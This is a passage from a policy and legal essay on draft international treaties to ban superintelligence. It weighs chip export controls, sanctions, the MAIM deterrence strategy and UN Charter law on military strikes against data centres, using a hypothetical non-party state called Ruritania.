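Suppose Ruritania, the fictional country with the suspicious data centre, never joined the treaty. Its government has bought 2,000 H100 chips through front companies and connected them under a warehouse. That is 125 times the 16-chip threshold for a covered cluster. At 2025 prices, the chips cost just over $60 million. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could complete 10^24 operations in about 15 days.

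Suppose an engineer who helped install equipment for an AI project in a country outside the treaty tells the American embassy about it. The parties have promised to offer people like her asylum and to protect her identity. The United States can pass her information to the treaty's technical staff or keep it to itself, because the drafts only encourage parties to cooperate in detecting such projects.

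If the United States shares what it knows, the council can ask Ruritania for an explanation or call for a challenge inspection. The drafts require a country to open a suspected site on its territory within 24 hours, but Ruritania is not a party and has not agreed to this. Neither draft makes clear whether other governments may count a refusal as evidence. The dispute procedure, which allows five days for an answer, covers only complaints against parties, so Ruritania could face an attack under the treaty without any right to a hearing.

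Meanwhile the parties can impose sanctions, freeze Ruritanian assets and go to the Security Council, though they hardly need the treaty to do so. They should already have been refusing to sell Ruritania AI chips, since both drafts are meant to keep such hardware from non-parties.

Read strictly, the drafts require more than proof that the chips exist before the United States can bomb the warehouse. The presumption of an aim to build superintelligence applies when somebody exceeds the limits on training, and Ruritania has not started training. The duty to declare covered clusters falls on parties, so it is unclear how a non-party could violate it. But the drafters evidently want to judge non-parties by the same rules, and Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Still, a cautious American president would look for evidence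 of a plan, such as training code or the recruitment of leading researchers. A less cautious one would reply that hiding 2,000 chips under a warehouse is evidence enough.

If Ruritania starts training, the run would pass 10^24 operations about 15 days later, and the presumption would then become available. Foreign governments would struggle to know when that happened. Satellites might detect the heat from the warehouse, but they can't count operations or show reliably whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. A government that waited for certainty might act too late. It could instead decide that the situation was "time-sensitive" and skip the sanctions, and no one else has to confirm that judgement before it acts.

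It would then have to choose a proportionate measure. Sabotaging the cooling system might stop the run without killing anyone, though perhaps only for a few weeks. A missile would be more reliable but might kill night-shift workers. The size of the cluster should matter too. A cluster of 17 H100s also exceeds the limit for undeclared chips, but would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations at the same efficiency. An air strike on such a small cluster would be hard to call proportionate, yet the drafts contain no scale that rules one out.

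Suppose the United States destroys the warehouse. It must publish its statement and stop once one of the conditions for ending the action is met. The other parties are forbidden to punish it if the strike was measured and within the rules. Ruritania isn't bound by the treaty and might try to retaliate, as might any ally that has also stayed out. The council reviews the strike only afterward, when it can't undo the destruction or the deaths of the night-shift workers.

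Ruritania could have avoided the use of force by not buying the chips, or by joining the treaty and declaring them. Predicting it would have been much harder. A Ruritanian minister who read both drafts would know that a hidden cluster might bring an attack, but not which country would attack, how much evidence it would require or how long it would try sanctions first. The drafters could narrow some of this discretion by setting a standard of proof and defining an emergency, but a violator could also learn from a more exact rule how far it can safely go.

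### Why put it in writing?

Few arms-control treaties, if any, authorise their members to attack countries that never joined. Defensive alliances allow force against outsiders, but normally only after an armed attack. Governments that feared the spread of nuclear weapons did not sign a treaty committing them to bomb every suspicious reactor. Critics of Yudkowsky's TIME article worried that an AI treaty allowing such attacks would be inflammatory in itself and would set a bad precedent for other disputes.

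He has pointed to Israel's destruction of the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with UN inspectors, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but none relied on a clause in an arms-control treaty authorising an attack. If anything, they suggest that governments willing to bomb a data centre would do so without Article XII.

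Yudkowsky's main reply is that a clear warning may prevent the attack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear weapon, but he would accept that risk. He wants all this to be very clear in advance because he thinks many wars have started when one side failed to foresee what would make another use force.

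Yudkowsky offers two historical examples. By one account, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the soft wording of British warnings for a willingness to compromise. Saddam Hussein may have misunderstood American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait supports his argument better than Poland does. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and signed a mutual assistance treaty with Poland a week before the invasion. Hitler seems to have doubted that Britain would act on these explicit commitments.

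Article XII is also less plain than the message Yudkowsky wants to send. He imagines diplomats telling North Korea that its data centre will be destroyed, whereas the drafts only permit any party to take action if it finds the evidence credible and milder measures inadequate. This is clearer than silence, and it leaves no excuse for thinking that the members had not considered force. But a violator could still hope that no member will go first. To send Yudkowsky's message, the leading powers would have to add a public commitment of their own.

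Scher and colleagues give another reason for being explicit. I think it is stronger than the argument from miscalculation because it doesn't depend on anyone being deterred. If states will sometimes use force anyway, a written clause lets negotiators set conditions on its use. The ban on annexation, the public statement and the later review all depend on the parties admitting that strikes might happen. But the same clause forbids the other parties to punish a strike that meets its conditions, so a government that now hesitates to bomb a neighbour's data centre for fear of sanctions would have less reason to hesitate.

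Even Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement as political support grows. The first document governments sign might therefore contain no authority to use force.

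## The case for keeping force out of the text

Many people who want an enforceable ban would leave air strikes out of it. Some think the countries controlling the supply of AI chips could stop everyone else from building superintelligence without attacking anyone. Others expect governments to sabotage or even bomb a dangerous project once they feel threatened enough, and see no need for a treaty to authorise it. Both groups could support the same treaty, with sanctions but no military clause, while expecting very different things to happen to a country that defied it.

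### Cutting off the chips

Suppose Ruritania stays outside the treaty and tries to build superintelligence. It would first try to buy chips from Nvidia, but the US government would refuse the export licence. If Ruritania's engineers designed their own chip, Taiwan would forbid TSMC to make it. Ruritania could build its own factory, but the finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government would block the sale. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate that market together with the American firm Micron. Ruritania might then try to rent computing power over the internet, but inspectors would be checking what the coalition's data centres were running.

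MIRI describes this supply chain in its reply to the objection that a ban would fail unless every country joined. It argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outside country would find it "virtually impossible" to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the stock outsiders already own would gradually shrink.

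MIRI concedes several points to these critics. A partial ban slows the most cautious governments while others race ahead. Countries outside the ban could hire away scarce researchers or host laboratories for companies that want to escape the rules at home. Small states might refuse to join because of the cost of monitoring.

Its answer combines rewards for joining with penalties for staying out. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Companies from non-member countries would lose the right to sell AI services in member countries, so they could not profit there by ignoring safety rules. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved to Ruritania to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to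 do safer work, which would make them more expensive for Ruritania to hire.

MIRI claims that partial adoption can be enough, but considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips joins. Ideally, it wants at least as much participation as the NPT, which nearly every country has joined. The coalition could manage without countries like Ruritania, which have few chips and no means of making them, but not without China.

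The draft by Scher and colleagues backs its chip controls, inspections and trade penalties with a clause on Protective Actions, which allows military force. Governments could delete that clause and adopt the peaceful measures if they thought those would work without it.

### Stockpiles, smugglers and better algorithms

A cut-off would leave Ruritania with the 2,000 H100s hidden under its warehouse. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett reports, a run started two years later would need only a ninth of the computation to reach the same result. Even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, the rest could finish that run in less than seven months.

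MIRI expects outsiders to progress more slowly than this. It accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks a state short of computing power would need many years to develop them. The disagreement is partly about who would do the research. Barnett's estimates describe a period when thousands of well-equipped researchers were improving algorithms and often publishing the results. If a ban stopped most of that work, Ruritania would have to rely largely on its own scientists. They might still make good progress because, as Scher points out, much of this research needs few chips.

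Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, is less optimistic than MIRI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor. Terrorists and other private groups might eventually be able to build it too.

Smuggling adds to the stock of chips outside the coalition. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, despite American export controls. That wide range shows how little outsiders could see. A coalition that tracked each chip from the factory would know more, particularly with China's help. Smugglers would also find it much easier to supply a warehouse of 2,000 chips than a data centre of 200,000,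 which needs its own power station and is hard to hide.

The controls would be much weaker if China stayed out. Huawei already sells AI chips that a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, makes without ASML's most advanced machines. MIRI says that China's attempts to reproduce the whole supply chain are progressing slowly because the hardware is complex. However, a government with a large budget can compensate for worse chips by using more of them, and each new export control gives it another reason to make its own. China would open its chip factories to inspection if it joined, but could sell their products to Ruritania if it didn't.

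The coalition's other members might not stay united either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises American export policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that each change disrupts the plans of allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It also argues that the Cold War logic of restricting chips no longer transfers cleanly to AI, because computing power during the Cold War depended almost entirely on hardware. A treaty might partly solve the problem of inconsistency by binding Washington to a stable policy, but it would still require the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to turn away some of their best customers for decades.

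Denying chips to outsiders would therefore delay them, probably by several years for a small country and less for China. Unless scientists learned to build superintelligence safely in that time, the coalition would have to persuade the outsiders to join.

### Making it costly to stay out

An early draft treaty did little to persuade them. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), then at the London AI company Conjecture, proposed a ban on developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 operations. Governments would also have to prohibit human-level AI, however little computation it needed, and regulate systems above 10^21 operations. They would report where large concentrations of AI hardware are and regularly test their ability to halt a training run before it crossed the limit or immediately afterwards.

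The enforcement article is vague. Parties promise "appropriate measures" and agree to negotiate over inspections. Elsewhere in the draft, they commit to reporting suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, settling disputes peacefully and negotiating to create an international agency. Miotti did not include military force. He also did not require parties to stop selling chips to countries that refused to sign, so a company in a member state could apparently have kept supplying Ruritania.

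The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shows how a treaty can close that gap. From 1990 its parties could not import the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-parties. Later restrictions covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. But a non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

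In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals. China joined the protocol the next year and India in 1992, and every member of the UN has now ratified it. Because the trade restrictions, the fund and affordable substitutes arrived within a few years of each other, nobody can be sure how much the restrictions achieved by themselves. The restrictions did not prevent a large black market in the 1990s.

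Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this kind of enforcement "outcasting". In a 2011 article, they challenged the view that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. They argued that the members of a legal system can enforce its rules by excluding violators from the benefits of cooperation. For example, when a country loses a case at the World Trade Organization and refuses to comply, the organization can allow the injured country to raise tariffs on the violator's goods.

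Members of an AI treaty could withhold more from outsiders than members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone could. A refrigerator manufacturer outside the Protocol lost sales but could still make refrigerators. A country outside the AI treaty would lose both sales and the chips it needed for the forbidden project, so exclusion might delay the project even if the government refused to abandon it.

Outcasting works badly against a country that has already lost most of the benefits it would be denied, or that wants something else more. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can respond to a government that pursues a dangerous technology. But sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and foreign governments resorted to sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme. Neither case suggests that exclusion alone would stop a determined government, and the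 Iranian case supports the view that states will use sabotage whatever the treaty contains.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of unwritten deterrence is "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argues that the leading AI powers already face Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

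The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control, so the threatened state has strong reasons to sabotage the project either way. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a prediction that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting for their rivals to use them. A government that expects such sabotage should see little point in trying to build superintelligence.

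Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders then tamper with the training data or quietly degrade the training run, so that the model performs poorly and its developers may not know why. If this fails, the attacker can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or power supply. The next step is a physical attack on the data centre, which the three think is probably unnecessary. After that come threats to targets unrelated to AI, and possibly a wider war.

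*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates the claim that MAIM already describes how states would behave from the claim that governments should try to make it more stable. People often confuse the two. A commenter on the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which presents the strategy, welcomed its candour about missiles but complained that it kept treating its recommendations as inevitable.

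The complaint is fair, because companies in the United States and China have continued to build larger data centres since 2025, and neither government has publicly admitted to holding back a project for fear of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that nobody has yet made the kind of bid that would provoke an attack, but that would also mean the threat is untested.

Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. A bid for superintelligence might begin with a data centre or training method that a company would want anyway, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for ordinary business. In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks) comes largely from the long period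 of uncertainty before it arrives. During that period, she argues, governments are more likely to miscalculate because they cannot tell how close a rival is.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that governments relying on MAIM might miss a real breakthrough or attack in response to one that never happened.

Relying on sabotage also gives governments a reason to strike early. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons can wait, because it can retaliate even after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds. A government that expects its rival to harden its data centres or spread the work across more sites may prefer to attack while it still can. The rival also has reason to hide the project and finish quickly. IAPS adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it has less hope of competing in AI by other means.

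Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state would gain less from attacking data centres that could recover quickly. But resilience would also weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way of preventing superintelligence, since a government has little reason to abandon a project that can survive sabotage.

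"Superintelligence Strategy" anticipates some of these objections. Its main example of a destabilising project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human involvement and each generation speeds up the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, and to distinguish such projects from ordinary uses of AI. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reassure both sides. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as imperfect but the best option available.

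These replies help with red lines more than with observation or timing. An intelligence recursion is a clearer trigger than a bid for dominance, but it takes place inside a company's computers and may look from outside like any other heavy computing. The proposed remedies also bring MAIM closer to a treaty. If two governments agreed which projects to forbid, admitted inspectors and explained how they would respond, they would already have much of an arms-control agreement.

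### What Stokes recommended

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published a report on how AGI might affect the rivalry between the United States and China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented it as a proposal to attack China.

The CNAS report itself, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), is more cautious. Stokes assumes for the purpose of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, but he makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive, and he calls his method "informed speculation". He argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

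One of his nine recommendations, on stopping China, is for the US government to hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". Others are to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI, track progress more closely, and create diplomatic channels with China. The exercise could lead officials to conclude that an air strike would be foolish.

TechRadar wrongly reported that Stokes's report suggests AGI is inevitable, but it also quoted him on the possible responses. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, whereas missiles and bombs would be the "final option" and "the most dangerous". This is close to the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

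Stokes wants to keep China from reaching AGI first while leaving the United States free to build it, so he is not proposing a ban. A treaty that prohibited superintelligence everywhere would at least apply the same rule to both countries. His report does show that officials can prepare for strikes without a treaty, though discussing the preparations in public invites condemnation. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat.

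### ControlAI's coalition

ControlAI's position is between relying on trade pressure and relying on sabotage. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a purely domestic ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament". It notes that Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly aim to build superintelligence, and argues that no plan can succeed if it leaves foreign rivals free to build it.

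In September 2026, Miotti set out ControlAI's alternative in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Countries would prohibit superintelligence at home, as the British and American bills would, and then seek bilateral agreements. "Credible deterrence" and the West's leverage over chips and computing power would back these agreements. Miotti rules out a global regulator and wants "a coalition of strong countries" that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it.

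This differs considerably from the treaty he drafted in 2023, which called for an international agency to verify compliance, adjust the computing limits and study how to control very powerful AI. That draft also banned human-level AI, whereas he now wants to prohibit only superintelligence. The new plan asks governments to give up less power. Two governments could also reach an agreement much faster than a hundred could. But each pair might define superintelligence differently, and a third country would have no obvious right to check whether the other two were keeping their promises.

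Miotti does not explain what credible deterrence would include. In June he had suggested that members could respond to an outside project with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation, and said that the size of the AI industry makes "potential intervention" possible. A government could take that phrase to mean sabotage or air strikes, or only trade restrictions. The vagueness probably helps a campaign that seeks support from several parties in several countries. An agreement would have to be clearer about at least the peaceful measures, because companies need to know which exports are illegal.

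He also writes that leverage over chips would verify the agreements. Leverage might persuade a country to admit inspectors, but the inspections would still have to be done. A plan that relies on Western leverage is also awkward to offer to China, because its government would be promising to stop its own research while the United States and its allies kept control of the hardware. MIRI's plan at least gives China a leading role in running the agreement.

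### When everyone knows but the treaty is silent

If a treaty included chip controls, inspections and sanctions but left out military force, few governments would conclude that their data centres were safe. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, according to Georgia Tech, Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian bank's data centre in Tehran. These attacks were part of a war, not attempts to stop superintelligence, but they make it hard to believe that governments would never bomb a data centre.

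Leaving force out of the text would make the treaty easier to sign. A government could accept the ban without telling its parliament that it had agreed to let other countries bomb its territory. An attacker could not claim that the treaty authorised its strike, and the other members would remain free to condemn or punish it. Leaders would also avoid committing themselves to a response before they knew the circumstances. American policy on Taiwan is similar. By law the United States regards an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter of "grave concern", but it has no treaty obligation to defend the island. Neither China nor Taiwan can be certain whether the United States would fight, so Chinese leaders have to allow for the possibility.

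The main loss from leaving force out of the treaty is control over how members use it. Negotiators can hardly set conditions on force, as the MIRI drafts do, if the treaty does not mention it. Ruritania might also wrongly conclude from the omission that the other states had rejected force.

The *Global Times* editorial is weak evidence of how Chinese officials might react to a military clause, because the newspaper was attacking an American discussion of strikes on China. Officials might react differently to a clause that China had helped to write and that also allowed action against American data centres.

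Some supporters of deterrence would also leave its thresholds unclear. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* combines MAIM with an international body that would control most of the world's advanced computing power, and deliberately keeps the thresholds for deterrence ambiguous. A developer who doesn't know where the limit lies may stay well below it. But a cautious government could cross it by accident, and a hostile one could falsely claim that someone else had. A treaty can leave out force without this ambiguity, by stating exactly how much computation it allows but not how members will respond to a violation.

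The most powerful members could also issue their warnings outside the treaty. In June 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate Security Council action to help any non-nuclear member that suffered or faced a nuclear attack. They made this promise in declarations accompanying a Council resolution rather than in the treaty. Washington and Beijing could likewise sign an AI treaty with no military clause and announce jointly that they would not allow anyone to build superintelligence. Other countries could then join the ban without endorsing the threat, and the two governments could withdraw the threat at any time without other members' consent.

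## Whether treaty-authorised force would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Lawyers generally accept two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and a state can defend itself under Article 51. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so an air strike under an AI treaty would have to fit one of these exceptions or rely on the target's consent.

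The UN Charter's ban on force also covers threats. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. Yudkowsky would have diplomats warn North Korea to shut down its data centre or see it destroyed. Under the ICJ's reasoning, that warning would be lawful only if bombing the data centre would be lawful.

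### What the Security Council can authorise

The Security Council can act once it finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, even if no attack has taken place. It found such a threat in the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004 and in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. It could find one in a training run that has harmed nobody. It could then order sanctions under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42 if it thought sanctions would be inadequate. All UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so Ruritania would be bound by them even though it never signed the AI treaty.

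Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen members to vote in favour and none of the five permanent members to vote against. The Council is the safest legal route to an air strike on Ruritania, but it offers almost no chance of lawful action against a project in the United States or China, because each can veto a resolution.

### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether a state can act before the attack, and they usually start with the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York State and set it on fire. An American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that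 was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

Some governments and lawyers believe that the Charter replaced Webster's test and that a state must now wait for an attack to begin. Others, including the British and American governments, accept anticipatory self-defence, which means force against an imminent attack. *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes the right of self-defence as a response to an "actual or imminent" attack. The ICJ left the question open in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States.

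Preventive self-defence, meaning force against a threat that may develop later, has much less support. The Bush administration claimed a right to it in 2002, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against imminent attacks but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

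Some governments have instead stretched the meaning of "imminent". In 2017 the British attorney general endorsed a list of factors drawn up by Daniel Bethlehem, a former Foreign Office lawyer. The factors include the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. On this view a state may strike when it has its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

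### Applying the test to a training run

The result depends on what the data centre is doing.

| | A run just over 10^24 operations | A run that may produce superintelligence within weeks | A system disabling foreign power grids on its government's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an armed attack? | No | Doubtful, unless the government plans one | Yes, if the damage is serious enough |
| Is it imminent? | No | Only on the widest reading | It has begun |
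| Is force necessary? | No, because milder measures have time to work | Possibly | Probably |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took more computation than the smallest of these runs, and nobody treated it as an attack. Superintelligence might still be years away, which would give governments time for sanctions and negotiations. The argument for self-defence would then fail on both imminence and necessity.

Suppose instead that Ruritania is training a far larger model, and that most experts see a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within weeks. Supporters of a strike can now argue that this is the last chance to act, because if nobody could switch the system off once it existed, waiting for it to attack would make self-defence pointless. This is a serious argument about imminence, but it assumes an armed attack to anticipate. There may be one if Ruritania's generals intend to use the model to disarm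 their neighbours. But if its scientists want to cure cancer and lose control by accident, it would be hard to call the result an attack by Ruritania, even though it could be far worse than most wars. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ rejected American claims of self-defence partly because the United States had not shown that Iran laid mines with the specific intention of harming US ships. Lawyers disagree about how much intention matters in general.

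Uncertainty about the danger also makes it harder to justify force as self-defence. A one-in-five chance of catastrophe would justify drastic measures in most areas of policy, but Webster's test requires a need that leaves no choice. If states could justify force by multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm, every state could do so. Several American companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a government in Moscow or Beijing that feared the result could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a data centre in Texas.

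Advocates of force might look for a legal basis other than self-defence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a duty to regulate AI from human rights law and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. This duty includes cooperating with other states, and it could help a government defend its restrictions on AI development against a legal challenge. But it is a much weaker argument for military force than for a ban. A state facing grave and imminent peril can also plead necessity under international law, but that plea cannot excuse aggression.

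Cyber sabotage might avoid the need to claim self-defence. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. Many people argue that the Stuxnet worm crossed the threshold, though no state has officially said so. Quietly corrupting Ruritania's training data would raise fewer legal difficulties than blowing up its cooling system, but might still violate other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

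### Consent given in advance

A government can allow foreign forces to fight on its territory. France sent troops to Mali in 2013 at the request of Mali's government, and few states objected. MIRI's draft treaty depends on a more far-reaching form of consent, which a government gives by signing and which must still be valid years later, even if that government is using force to resist an attack.

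The African Union (AU) has a clause of this kind. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the AU a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Only the AU's Assembly of national leaders can decide to intervene, whereas Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party act alone. Each AU member arguably consented to such intervention by joining.

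Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional organisations from enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Some lawyers think this rule does not apply when a state has consented to the intervention in advance. African governments agreed in 2005 that the Council should approve such interventions, though they wanted it to be able to approve urgent ones afterwards. A worldwide AI coalition may not count as a regional organisation. But if African states need the Council's approval to stop a genocide on their own continent, it is hard to see why a coalition with no regional connection should have more freedom to stop a training run.

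The AU has never sent troops under Article 4(h). In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council proposed a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused. Burundi refused, and the next month AU leaders decided not to send the force without its agreement.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is a more alarming example. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the new republic's independence and constitution. Article IV allowed each of them to "take action" if joint action was impossible, with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty had created. The article did not specify whether this included military action. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Cyprus has long argued that the treaty could not authorise force contrary to the Charter, and on the day of the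 invasion the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention.

The coup government fell within days, but Turkey began a second offensive three weeks later, and its troops remain in the north of the island. Article XII, like the Cyprus treaty, limits an attacker to a single purpose, and it adds a ban on permanent occupation. But as in Cyprus, the attacking government would be the first to judge whether it was keeping within the limits.

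Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can withdraw its consent. Many think consent must exist when the foreign forces arrive, and that a government that fires on them has plainly withdrawn it. Others reply that states bind themselves by treaty all the time, and that a promise would be worthless if any violator could cancel it. The MIRI drafters want the promise to bind a state even after it formally withdraws from the treaty. This has some legal support, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty provide that some obligations continue after a state leaves. But few courts would readily find that a state had permanently consented to the bombing of its territory.

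The consent must also be genuine. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained through an unlawful threat of force. If Washington and Beijing threatened to destroy Ruritania's data centre unless it joined, Ruritania could later argue that it had never validly joined. Refusing to sell it chips would probably not void the treaty, because the article does not cover ordinary economic pressure.

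### States that never signed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. If Ruritania stayed outside the treaty, it would break no treaty obligation by building a hidden cluster of AI chips, even if every other government had agreed to ban such clusters. Their agreement also could not remove Ruritania's protection from force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

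The parties could try to settle the matter among themselves by promising not to treat the strike as aggression. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement, so a party could still condemn an unlawful strike at the UN, whatever it had promised in Article XII.

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the UN, lists the ban on aggression among these norms. Lawyers dispute whether every unlawful use of force is serious enough to be aggression, but the General Assembly's 1974 definition includes bombarding another state's territory. Under Article 44 of the Convention, the parties could not delete the offending clause and keep the rest, so on a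 strict reading, an unlawful authorisation to bomb non-parties could void the chip controls and inspections as well.

Judges would probably try to avoid this result by reading Article XII as consistent with the Charter, and the article's reference to self-defence would help them. But if the article permits only the self-defence that the Charter already allows, it gives the parties almost no new power against outsiders.

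### Article XII compared with Article 51

In the first paragraph of Article XII, the parties recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere on earth "would be a threat to all Parties". They are free to declare this, and doing so might help persuade the Security Council that there is a threat to the peace. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, and the draft's next sentence asserts a right to self-defence under that article without mentioning this condition.

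The drafters then claim that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI". This would allow force against research before ASI exists, and perhaps before anyone knows whether it would be dangerous. Defenders of anticipatory self-defence usually have in mind an enemy that has the means to attack and is about to use them. The drafters are describing preventive self-defence, which most states reject.

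The second paragraph does refer to imminence, allowing a party to act on credible evidence that someone "imminently intends" to carry out activities aimed at developing superintelligence. But only the research has to be imminent. A state that planned to start a ten-year programme next Monday would meet the condition, even though any attack would be a decade away.

The requirements that force be necessary, proportionate and a last resort fit the law of self-defence much better. But states acting under Article 51 of the UN Charter must report to the Security Council immediately, and their right to act lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Article XII includes neither rule. It makes an appeal to the Council optional and allows the attacker to delay its public statement.

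The parties also cannot change whether a strike is aggression by agreeing not to call it that. Under the law of state responsibility, other states must not recognise the results of a serious breach of a peremptory norm as lawful. The promise not to retaliate would not bind Ruritania. If the strike was unlawful and serious enough to count as an armed attack, Ruritania could itself claim self-defence under Article 51, and its allies outside the treaty could help it.

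Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a case in which international law has codified protective action. Chapter VII supports a collective decision by the Security Council, but Article XII of the treaty does not require any council to approve a strike. According to the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, experts would review the text and governments would negotiate it. They would probably have to rewrite Article XII more than any other article.

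### When a data centre is a lawful target

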